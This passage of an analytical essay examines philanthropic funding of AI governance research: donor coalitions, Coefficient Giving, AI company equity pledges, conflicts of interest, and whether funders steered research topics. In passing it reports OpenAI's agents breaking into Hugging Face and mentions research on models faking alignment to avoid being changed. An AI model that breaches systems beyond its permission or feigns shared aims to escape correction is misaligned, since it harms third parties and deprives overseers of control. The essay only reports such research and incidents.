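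The year spending took off is less certain. It jumped in 2017 if the grant to OpenAI counts as governance, and otherwise in 2019, with the funding of CSET. The 2026 dataset's uncorrected series puts the jump in 2022 and 2023, but this is the least convincing dating because it depends on leaving out the largest governance grant of the period.

It is also unclear which group of funders spent more in 2017 and 2018. In the low estimates, ethics grants came to about $3.5 million a year and catastrophic-risk funders spent about $2 million. In the high estimates, catastrophic-risk funders spent slightly more, about $12 million against $10.5 million, but $9 million of that was the OpenAI grant. Without it, the public-interest foundations and their allies spent more in both years, although most accounts of the field now focus mainly on Open Philanthropy.

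Whether governance received more than technical safety research in 2023 also depends on whether CSET is counted. In the 2026 dataset, technical work received $24.6 million that year and governance received $18.4 million. Adding CSET's $11 million raises the governance total to $29.4 million. Someone who puts CSET in a separate national security category would still find that technical work received more.

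## More funders and a larger pool of money, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT brought AI to the attention of heads of government, and more of the large American foundations began to fund work on it. On 1 November 2023, during the first international summit on AI safety, held in England, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. Two years later, a similar group planned to spend $500 million. By late 2026, shareholders in two AI companies had promised or set aside several hundred billion dollars for good causes, though very little of it had reached a charity.

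### Ten foundations, twice

The 2023 group consisted of the Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Packard, Kapor, Heising-Simons and Open Society foundations, Omidyar Network, Democracy Fund and the Wallace Global Fund. Their aims included protecting democracy and rights, helping workers cope with AI and making companies more accountable. It is unclear how much of the $200 million was new money, because a foundation can count grants it would have made anyway toward its commitment.

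Humanity AI followed in October 2025, with a plan to spend its $500 million over five years. Humanity AI (2026) lists ten founding partners. Six of them (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard) had joined the earlier pledge. The other four are the Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. Mellon is best known for funding the arts and humanities and Lumina for higher education, which helps explain why the coalition's aims include human creativity as well as the economy and security. If the coalition spends $100 million a year, its annual giving will be more than four times what the joint ethics fund of 2017 gave away in total.

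Much of this money will pay for things other than AI governance research. In September 2026 the coalition announced a $10 million open call, equal to 2 percent of its planned spending, for American projects on education, labour or the arts. The people most affected by AI must lead the projects. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years and excludes projects that are mainly research. Workers could apply for money to organise around rules for AI in the workplace, and teachers could apply to hold an assembly to write guidelines for schools. Audits and tests of AI systems also qualify, but a project that only studied how schools use AI would not.

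The joint ethics fund had favoured universities over advocacy groups, and this call does much to correct that imbalance, though it will probably produce less evidence about which rules work. The coalition hoped to reach groups that had never seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI, and six weeks was a short time for such groups to apply.

### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

For most of its history, Open Philanthropy gave away one couple's fortune. When it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it opened its funds to other donors and offered free advice to anyone who wanted to give a significant amount. It had already been advising outside donors for about two years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that those donors had given more than $300 million to causes Coefficient recommended, mostly in global health.

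Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that the organisation was on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

These totals include work on malaria vaccines and farm animals, so they reveal little about how much it spends on AI governance. Its 2025 awards of known size to GovAI, RAND and Oxford come to about $14 million, or 1.4 percent of the $1 billion. This is a minimum, because the funder also supports governance work at other groups. For comparison, Redwood Research, a technical safety group, received $36 million in November 2025.

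Coefficient Giving has also become clearer about what it wants. In 2020 Muehlhauser could not offer a list of policies worth pursuing. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen divided the work into visibility, safeguards and capacity.

Visibility means knowing what the most advanced AI systems can do before a disaster reveals it. Researchers might test whether a model can help design a biological weapon, or whether it pretends to share its developers' aims during training to avoid being changed. They might also study how much model access outside auditors need.

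Safeguards can be technical or legal. Berger and Oehlsen were interested in "if-then" policies, under which a company promises specific protections once its models reach a certain level of ability. They also considered some legislation valuable, including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. This is a considerable change from 2016, when Karnofsky suspected that regulation would do more harm than good. The last part, capacity, covers training and institutions, and differs little from the field-building of earlier years.

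Berger and Oehlsen's doubts about rules that would not reduce the worst risks matter more now that other donors follow the organisation's advice. They also thought it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. They may be right, but their view makes it harder to answer critics who say that funding security research encourages a race.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, because nobody was responsible for some of the critical problems. In Karnofsky's original account of hits-based giving, staff looked for people with unusual ideas and backed them. With Tailwind, staff start from unsolved problems and look for people to work on them, which is closer to strategic philanthropy. Berger's letter had promised more "proactive" grantmaking of this kind, which suits a funder that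 expects to have more money than good applications.

### Middle powers and government institutes

Researchers excluded from Humanity AI's call could have applied two days later for grants from another fund of the same size. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures set a deadline of 23 October 2026 for proposals on how "middle powers", such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, could help make AI safe. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Astralis expected a first application to take less than an hour and promised a final decision within eight weeks.

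The two funders reason that the United States or China will almost certainly build the first AI systems able to automate AI research, but that both need other countries. Some are essential to the chip supply chain, and others could check whether the great powers are keeping an agreement. The funders cite the European Union's AI Act and Britain's AI Safety Institute as evidence that such countries have already made a difference. They wanted work on how middle powers can gain and use leverage. The advisers include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Robert Trager, who was a visiting researcher at GovAI in 2020.

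The effect here could be good or bad, the same uncertainty that troubled Open Philanthropy. A country that gains influence over the chip supply chain might use it to demand safety tests, or to get a better price for its exports. Still, this is one of the few recent funding calls specifically for AI governance research, and it covers a subject that the large grants to Washington think tanks mostly did not.

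Some governments now spend more than philanthropists on one part of the field, the testing of advanced models. In 2023 Britain put £100 million (roughly $125 million) into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. That money was for more than one year, but it exceeded the highest estimate of what philanthropies worldwide spent on AI governance in 2023, $89 million. The American institute started much smaller. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, less than CSET probably spends in a typical year.

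Neither institute replaces a research centre that studies law or international politics. Berger told Smith that government institutes have also had trouble keeping staff. He thinks philanthropists should build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, partly because the people they train could later work for regulators.

### Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26 percent of the company and can appoint its board. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued this stake at about $220 billion in May 2026, and *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued it at about $130 billion in October. The first figure implies that OpenAI is worth nearly $850 billion and the second $500 billion, so Olson was probably using an older valuation.

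The OpenAI Foundation has programmes on curing diseases, "AI resilience" and civil society. The resilience programme is the closest to AI governance, but the foundation describes it as support for practical technical solutions. Its announcements in September 2026 were about health data, forecasts for small farmers and voice technology. The foundation also added Paul Christiano to its board that month. He had advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions at the time of its $30 million grant to OpenAI.

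Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, discussed the foundation with Berger in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the record of a public debate in July 2026. Reich said the foundation had pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of the year, which is less than 1 percent of its stake at either valuation. He pointed out that it could legally keep this pledge by moving the money into a donor-advised fund. Berger suspected the foundation would not consider this permissible.

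On 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. The fund may make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers harmed by AI. It may not use its Anthropic shares to pay for lobbying or political giving.

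The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. This structure makes the fund flexible but leaves Anthropic in control, and unlike a private foundation, the fund is not legally required to pay out a minimum amount each year.

About half of Anthropic's staff have also pledged some of their shares to charity. The company matches each share from longer-serving staff with three of its own, and each share from newer staff with one. Its seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their personal equity. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) found that Anthropic's filing for its stock listing describes the founders' pledges as revocable statements of intent with no legal force.

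Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a record valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The table values its commitments at the 23 November closing price of $87.64 a share. The staff figures are based on TechCrunch's estimates.

| Source | Value | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130–220 billion | $1 billion promised for 2026 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Holds the shares, with no timetable for giving |
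| Anthropic staff pledges | $21 billion | Many staff cannot sell or give most of their shares before spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $49 billion | Depend on the staff pledges |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $118 billion | Not binding, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell |

Staff could sell some shares immediately, up to a limit of 10 percent on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). But shares that employees have pledged, or even given to a donor-advised fund, can take a long time to become grants that pay salaries. For example, in November Anthropic pledged a smaller gift of $50 million to a donor-advised fund for nonprofits around San Francisco. The first $500,000, or 1 percent, went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes.

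### What $40 billion a year assumes

Ransohoff, who worked at the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI companies would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Donors would give about $37 billion a year if they spent 10 percent of those assets annually. Berger rounded the assets to perhaps $400 billion and the annual giving to $40 billion. He compared this giving to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than 10 percent of all American giving. About half of the $40 billion would come from the OpenAI Foundation.

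The projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would complete their planned stock listings. Donors can seldom spend shares in a private company, but a listing gives them a market to sell them in. Anthropic's listing made that part of the forecast more likely, but the sums can change quickly. The shares opened at $111.50 and were worth $87.64 two trading days later. Canelakes calculated that the fund, staff pledges and matches had lost $12 billion in value since TechCrunch added them up on the first day.

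The rate of spending is just as uncertain. At 5 percent, the usual annual minimum for private foundations, $400 billion in assets would produce $20 billion a year. Reich noted that even after earlier waves of new wealth, rich people tended to give away only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, the same assets would produce $4 billion to $6 billion.

Reich is particularly worried about donor-advised funds, which give donors their tax benefit at once and have no deadline for passing the money on. Berger was less worried. He estimated that these funds held roughly $300 billion and paid out around 20 percent a year on average, well above the minimum for private foundations. Reich replied that such averages combine donors who empty their accounts within a few years with others who leave the money there for life.

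There is also reason to expect more than $40 billion. Someone who thinks AI will make the world extremely rich within ten years has little reason to save charitable money for later and a strong reason to spend it on getting through those years safely. Reich thought donors with "the courage of their convictions" would give quickly. Many of Anthropic's staff presumably hold something like this view, but there is little evidence yet of how they will act on it.

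### How much could reach governance research?

Most of the new money will go to causes other than AI governance research. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected more donors. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes charities that give cash transfers or help wild animals preparing for gifts from people made rich by AI. At least one Anthropic founder planned to donate to a federal savings programme for children.

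Anthropic has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs. Some of that money should pay for research that governments can use. The company has promised another $150 million for Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help the nonprofits use AI. According to Fortune (2026), at least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free credits for Anthropic's products. This support may help the nonprofits, and it also introduces them to a product they may later buy.

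Anthropic also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. This is political spending rather than charity or research. In its announcement, Anthropic said it also supported tighter controls on chip exports. The Public Benefit Fund's shares cannot be used for lobbying, but the company can still make gifts like this one from its other money.

One percent of the $40 billion would be $400 million a year, more than four times the highest estimate of philanthropic spending on AI governance research in 2023 and about 34 times what GovAI spent in 2025. The field would struggle to use that much well. GovAI can find plenty of applicants, but there are few experienced researchers to train them. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending philanthropic money is hard and "not an automatic step".

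Berger expects established organisations like his to guide well under half of the new giving. Individual donors could therefore support governance researchers whom Coefficient Giving would turn down. They could also all ask the same few friends for advice, as the FTX Future Fund's regrantors often did.

### When AI shares pay for research on AI companies

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Redwood had the staff to do this partly because of $36 million from Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) uses this case to raise the concern that, if AI fortunes pay for the next groups like Redwood, the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on what those companies are worth.

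A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would take about $14 billion off the combined value of its fund, staff pledges and matches, which is about 160 times the highest estimate of philanthropic spending on AI governance in 2023. A strict new law could cause such a fall, and some of the researchers this money supports will be deciding whether to recommend such laws.

A single paper is unlikely to move the share price, so the researcher who writes it has little direct reason to hold back. A grantmaker who chooses among many such projects has more reason, and a donor who still works at Anthropic has the most, because they would be paying for research that could reduce their own savings and annoy their boss. Such a donor might fund it anyway, and people who joined a company because they worried about AI may well want someone to check it, but a field should not have to rely on that.

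Coefficient Giving has its own links to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company early, and Karnofsky is married to one of its founders. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. They have not named the nonprofit. The transfer removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but if the nonprofit keeps the shares to pay for future grants, its budget will still rise and fall with Anthropic's value. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

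Recipients' rules do not yet cover all of these arrangements. GovAI's current rule against donations from for-profit organisations should exclude money from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, because a for-profit company owns the fund. But the rule does not cover gifts from Anthropic employees or from the OpenAI Foundation, which is a nonprofit. A donor-advised fund can also hide the donor's name, so the recipient may not know there is a conflict of interest to manage.

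Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. Asterisk, the magazine that hosted Berger's debate with Reich, states at the end of the transcript that it receives funding from Coefficient Giving and keeps full editorial control. Disclosure lets readers judge for themselves but does not change the incentive.

Reich suggests that new donors give through organisations such as Coefficient Giving, because few of them want to hire a large staff. This would also put a professional grantmaker between an Anthropic employee and a group that criticises Anthropic, although the employee could still stop giving. Selling the employee's Anthropic shares promptly would protect such a group more, because a later fall in the share price could not shrink the grant.

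Reich's deeper objection is that large-scale philanthropy turns private wealth into public influence, with help from taxpayers. He can accept it when donors pay for long experiments and then ask voters or legislators to adopt the results. Berger thinks this standard is too demanding for people trying to do good with their own money, and points out that many of the people he wants to help, such as children at risk of malaria, can't vote in American elections. AI governance research can meet Reich's test fairly easily, since officials are free to ignore it, but paying for officials' advisers or for campaigns is harder to defend.

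Having more donors will not necessarily make recipients more secure. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But a research group funded by the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's fund and ten Anthropic employees could still lose most of its income if AI shares collapsed. Older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, whose money came from other industries, could probably keep making grants, though research-only projects are not eligible for the open call they support through Humanity AI.

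## Whether funders steered the research agenda

Critics of the large donors to AI governance research say the donors' money determined which questions researchers asked. The donors had the opportunity to steer the research because few others would pay for it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a study of publications from January 2020 to March 2025, found that AI companies published research on safety but consistently gave policy and governance low priority.

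### Steering and selection

A donor can shape research by choosing whom to fund, as Open Philanthropy did when it backed Dafoe, or by naming topics in a call for proposals, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2015. It can also found an institution, whose director, location and first hires will influence its research for years. Finally, it can fund scholarships and fellowships, which affect who is available to do research later.

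Any of these can involve steering, where researchers study something they would not otherwise have chosen. They can also involve selection, where a funder finds people who already share its view and gives them the time and staff to pursue it.

Funders can shift the balance of a field by choosing whom to support, even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose 100 researchers are evenly divided between catastrophic risks and present harms, and a donor pays for 50 more who study catastrophic risks. The share studying catastrophic risks rises from 50 to 67 percent. Everyone is working on what they believe in, but a senator looking for an expert is now twice as likely to find one who worries about catastrophe as one who worries about present harms. Critics who object to the field's balance therefore don't need to show that any researcher changed their views for money.

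### What evidence would tell them apart?

The most convincing evidence would come from comparing people who narrowly won or missed a grant, since they should have had similar interests beforehand. If the winners later moved towards the funder's topic and the losers did not, the grant probably steered them. If both groups worked on the topic, the funder had selected people who already planned to work on it. The 2015 competition would suit such a study, although few applicants were close to the cut-off.

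Without a list of rejected applicants, one could still compare what recipients published before and after their grants. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) matched about 49,800 AI papers to their funders, which shows that tracing funders on a large scale is possible. It found that research funded by large technology companies was becoming less common at top conferences but more influential as measured by citations. The same method could be used to track foundations' grantees, though it sometimes misidentifies a funder and can't show why a trend occurred.

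*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety, ethics or governance and found that they had an average of 4.4 years' experience. Many of them must have entered the field when large donors were already paying for jobs in it, so they cannot compare its research agenda with an earlier one from their own experience.

One study can also have several kinds of funder. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, acknowledges funding from the joint ethics fund, Open Philanthropy and the Minerva Research Initiative, through which the US Department of Defense pays for social science. The survey's questions therefore can't reasonably be attributed to just one funder.

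*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) examined computer science faculty at four leading universities. Of the 33 who worked on AI ethics and whose funding it could trace, 32 had received money from large technology companies at some stage, including as students or employees. The paper argues that such funding lets companies decide what gets researched, but the figure shows only that the funding was common, which does not establish that it influenced what the faculty studied.

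### Advanced AI

Researchers were asking about advanced AI well before the largest donors began funding the field. Bo and colleagues trace AI safety's intellectual roots to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, citing a 2008 work by Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy made its first grant on the subject in 2015. Bostrom's institute had turned towards AI while it was funded mainly by James Martin, who had not asked it to do so. Dafoe set up his group at Yale in 2016, a year before Open Philanthropy first funded it.

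There is little evidence that individual researchers changed topic afterwards. After the 2015 competition, Open Philanthropy's staff worried that applicants were calling their work AI safety when they would have done it anyway. Asaro's project on legal liability, for instance, used the language of the call for proposals but was mostly about familiar systems.

Institutions changed more. CSER planned its first research post in AI policy only after it had won money in the 2015 competition.

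Open Philanthropy could not have built the field only by funding people who already shared its focus on transformative AI. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that relatively few people in AI governance did, which he found understandable because the subject was speculative and beyond most people's planning horizon. Open Philanthropy therefore funded work that it thought would help, whatever the researcher's motive, and paid to train newcomers. Funding people with other motives gives some protection against a field of like-minded people, but training newcomers may make the field more like-minded if it attracts mostly those who already agree.

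### Chips and China

CSET's staff brought some of its questions about China with them, since Hannas and Toner had studied Chinese technology in earlier jobs.

The work on chips looks more like a change of direction. Flynn went from studying the global politics of AI with Dafoe to studying export controls on chipmaking equipment with CSET's Saif Khan. This narrower subject suited officials because they could act on it. Open Philanthropy's case for CSET had emphasised good advice and the danger of accidents. If CSET's researchers and policymakers choose its subjects, as CSET says, the grant mattered mostly because it put researchers in Washington, where officials' concerns influenced them.

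MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, worked in the same area as CSET. Muehlhauser included both its work and Khan's in a list of helpful research on chips, AI workers and similar subjects, which he selected regardless of who had funded it.

CSET's researchers might also have influenced their donor, but Berger and Oehlsen say that Open Philanthropy had always expected advanced AI to cause intense economic and military competition. CSET's work may only have added detail to that view.

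Other security donors had more definite aims. Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project is the clearest case of a donor creating an institution to pursue his own question, though its director had already worked on that question at the commission Schmidt chaired. Hewlett's staff justified the Cyber Initiative partly by saying that company funding had skewed research, so they evidently believed that money could steer think tanks.

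### Bias and accountability

Concern about biased software also came before most of the money. According to Bo and colleagues, AI ethics grew out of older research on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum when systems in use caused visible, documented harm. MacArthur funded Data & Society early, in 2014, but the joint ethics fund began only after ProPublica's investigation of software used in courts.

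Some grants more clearly changed what people did. Chequeado, the Argentine fact-checking outlet, used its grant to investigate AI. Ford paid for one post at AI Now to guide research on civil rights, a much narrower purpose than most of Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI had. Harvard and MIT did not sustain their collaboration beyond the joint fund's support. This may have been because the funders had steered the work, or because there was no money to pay staff who wanted to continue.

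The ethics foundations were at least as selective as Open Philanthropy. MacArthur gave by invitation only, and the joint fund relied heavily on personal networks. The joint fund's three largest donors also sat on the board that distributed its awards, which gave them more direct control than a donor has after making a general support grant. Anyone who examines Open Philanthropy's grants closely because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic has a similar reason to examine the joint fund's, since Hoffman has ties to OpenAI and Microsoft.

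### What the studies measured

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself by analysing four parts of its culture: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that the community's recruitment and production of knowledge reinforce each other, and that its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

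One hypothetical example is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI, then decides on a career in reducing AI risks and takes a job building language models. Donors pay for some of the career advice and community-building that reach such students. Because the students are convinced before anyone offers them a salary, a funder can seem to be selecting people who already share its views when its earlier grants helped to persuade them.

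This makes steering harder to distinguish from selection, though the study can't show how often it happens. The study also deliberately leaves out most of the AI ethics community, so it can't show whether ethics donors and their recipients reinforce one another's ideas in the same way. The paper appeared in a special journal issue on AI and power. The issue's editors, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, thought that a small group of industrialists limited what researchers could say in mainstream computer science publications.

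The 2026 grants dataset discussed earlier includes an attempt to compare funding directly with research. Its compiler calculates how many papers the whole field produces per dollar, uses this average to predict the number of papers on each subject, and compares the prediction with the results of a keyword search. For example, if the field averages ten papers per million dollars, a subject with $20 million should have 200 papers. If the search finds 50, the subject has four times as much funding as its paper count would predict.

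By this measure, governance funding was high relative to the number of publications. The calculation compares totals for the whole period, so it can't show whether the funding or the research came first. The search covers only one preprint server, where governance research is probably under-represented because so much of it appears as think-tank reports and law articles. The dataset's grant records are also incomplete, and the compiler warns that any explanation of cause is interpretation.

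The dataset shows that a subject can grow without much philanthropy. Papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, with only about $1 million in itemised grants. AI companies had their own reasons to pay for that work. They had much less reason to pay for governance research, so donors probably had more influence over it.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and 5 percent of papers provided more than 85 percent of the connections between the two.

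This pattern could come from two groups of donors each paying their own researchers, or from differences in training and method. The study did not measure funding. The near-equal numbers are some evidence that catastrophic-risk money did not crowd ethics out of AI research, but they depend partly on which conferences the study included, and most of these papers are not about governance. The division between researchers was also less strict than the 83 percent figure alone suggests, since 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record.

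Bo and colleagues come closest to asking about research that was never done. Their survey included 25 governance researchers, and they also interviewed 17 people about studies that collect data directly from human subjects, such as interviews and behavioural experiments. Researchers generally agreed that AI safety and ethics needed more of this evidence. The main obstacles were a lack of time, money and access to participants. This suggests that funding affects researchers' methods as well as their topics. But the study does not separate foundations from other funders, and people interested in such methods were probably more willing to be interviewed.

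### Cremer and Kemp on dependence and dissent

The best-known criticism from inside the field is *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at CSER, both of which had received money from the donors they discussed. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combines the hope that technology will let humans become something better, the aim of maximising total well-being, and the belief that the far future matters overwhelmingly.

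Cremer and Kemp thought few people held all three views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some of those would want to maximise total well-being. Cremer and Kemp thought it reckless to let an unrepresentative group decide which risks everyone should take, though they did not claim that the views' unpopularity proved the approach wrong.

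Their example was Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, in which Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk in the next hundred years. He recommends research into safe advanced AI instead of delaying or stopping its development. They suspected that this recommendation came partly from a belief that humanity needs advanced technology to fulfil its potential, or that nobody can stop such technology from being developed. A reader without these beliefs might consider a moratorium first.

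Cremer and Kemp wrote that the approach "appears to resonate with key funders", and counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants on AI risk by December 2021. This is mainly an argument that funders favored existing ideas, since Bostrom had published the central ones in 2002 and 2003, before Open Philanthropy existed. *The Precipice* is also a less typical example now, because the Future of Life Institute, which worries about the same risks, called for a pause in advanced AI development in 2023. Buterin's gift to the institute probably made that easier, which supports the more general worry about dependence on funders.

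Cremer described more direct pressure in a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*. Senior scholars had privately told the two authors that criticising central figures in effective altruism could lose them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Some had tried to prevent publication. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Other people privately thanked the authors for saying what they themselves would not dare to write. Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

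Several funders replied in the comments. One person was glad the paper was out and wrote that whoever had predicted that funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of Effective Altruism Funds expressed interest in funding critiques of the movement's popular ideas. Another commenter thought the hostility had more to do with the paper's quality, because it covered too much and made claims without the arguments they needed.

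These replies are reassuring about the funders' intentions, but they came after publication, when the senior scholars' fear had already done some harm. A researcher who keeps quiet to protect a grant has changed their work even if the funder would not have minded. The evidence, one detailed account and some anonymous thanks, doesn't show how many researchers did this.

The commenters also disagreed about what a funder may reasonably demand. One argued that a Christian or animal-rights foundation can prefer applicants who share its aims. Another replied that a funder who wants to understand a subject should judge researchers on rigour, not conclusions. They can both be right, since a foundation that cares about catastrophic AI risk may decline to fund a study of biased lending, but it should not penalise a grantee who finds that the catastrophic risk is small.

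Berger and Oehlsen note that groups funded by Open Philanthropy reached opposing conclusions about whether language models help people make biological weapons. Open Philanthropy also held an essay contest to challenge its views on AI risk and gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly disagreed with those views. This is good evidence that it did not simply pay for the answers it wanted, but it doesn't show that the funder let researchers choose the questions, since it chose the contest's subject.

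Critics also had outlets within the field. In May 2023 Cremer and Kemp's institutes held a workshop on pluralism, and a group of attendees said in the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* that the field had not yet achieved the range of methods and perspectives it needed. Cremer and Kemp republished their critique as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024).

### The dispute over fellows in Congress

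In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was leading an inquiry into AI regulation, and his three main allies on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

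Critics quoted by Politico feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. Open Philanthropy's links with OpenAI and Anthropic made this more troubling, since both companies had a stake in the rules. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later called such placements a conflict of interest.

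The Horizon Institute, which runs the fellowships, replied that hosts decide what fellows work on and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. According to the Washington Examiner, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Some fellows have published essays against both the apocalyptic view of AI and burdensome regulation.

Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert overstates the secrecy. Open Philanthropy lists the grant for the first group of fellows in its public grants database and has named the fellows and their hosts. The senators' interest in long-term risk also did not necessarily spare the companies from regulation, since Blumenthal's proposed licences would have restricted them too.

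The reply that hosts choose the fellows' tasks does not fully answer the criticism. Even if a senator chooses the task, the fellow decides which experts to call and which dangers to put first in a memo. Open Philanthropy openly favoured people who shared its focus on long-term effects when it selected the original fellows, so Horizon's later rule against ideological screening does not cover them.

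Evidence of what the fellows changed is mostly circumstantial. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow's work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another's research on export controls at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill giving American customers priority for advanced chips, but his office did not say whether the fellow had helped. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare offices that hosted a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but did not get one.

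The dispute is about practice more than research, but it bears on the research agenda because officials who want advice on catastrophic risk create demand for studies of it. Matheny told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner. Hearing that gives a young researcher a good reason to study chips, regardless of who pays their salary.

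### How much did each mechanism matter?

Funders most clearly affected what people studied by founding institutions, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. CSET gave researchers jobs close to officials, and a large body of work on chips, AI workers and China followed. Donors did not control all of this work, but without them much of it would probably have been smaller or come later. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a cost of building outside universities, which is that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Institutions that share a donor may be slower to notice a mistake they all make.

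Paying for careers may influence the research agenda more in the long run, but the evidence for this is only moderate. Most GovAI fellows still work in AI governance a year after their fellowship, and Heim went from a fellowship there to leading work at RAND. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology paper, found that people with mixed credentials connect the universities and companies that do AI safety research, so one person's training can affect several institutions. Nobody has shown how many of these people would have entered the field without the funding, or which questions they would have studied.

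Funders certainly changed the balance of the field by choosing whom to fund. The evidence for this is strong for all three groups of donors, and it mostly shows them selecting researchers. There is only weak evidence that grants changed the questions established researchers studied. The evidence that critics kept quiet for fear of losing a grant is credible but comes from very few people.

Calls for proposals have the weakest record of steering research. The 2015 call changed how some applicants described their work more than it changed the work itself, perhaps because many of the grants were too small to justify a new direction. The 2026 call on middle powers is a better test because its grants are larger and Washington's think tanks had mostly neglected the subject. If its winners are new to the subject and keep working on it after the money runs out, that would be good evidence of steering.
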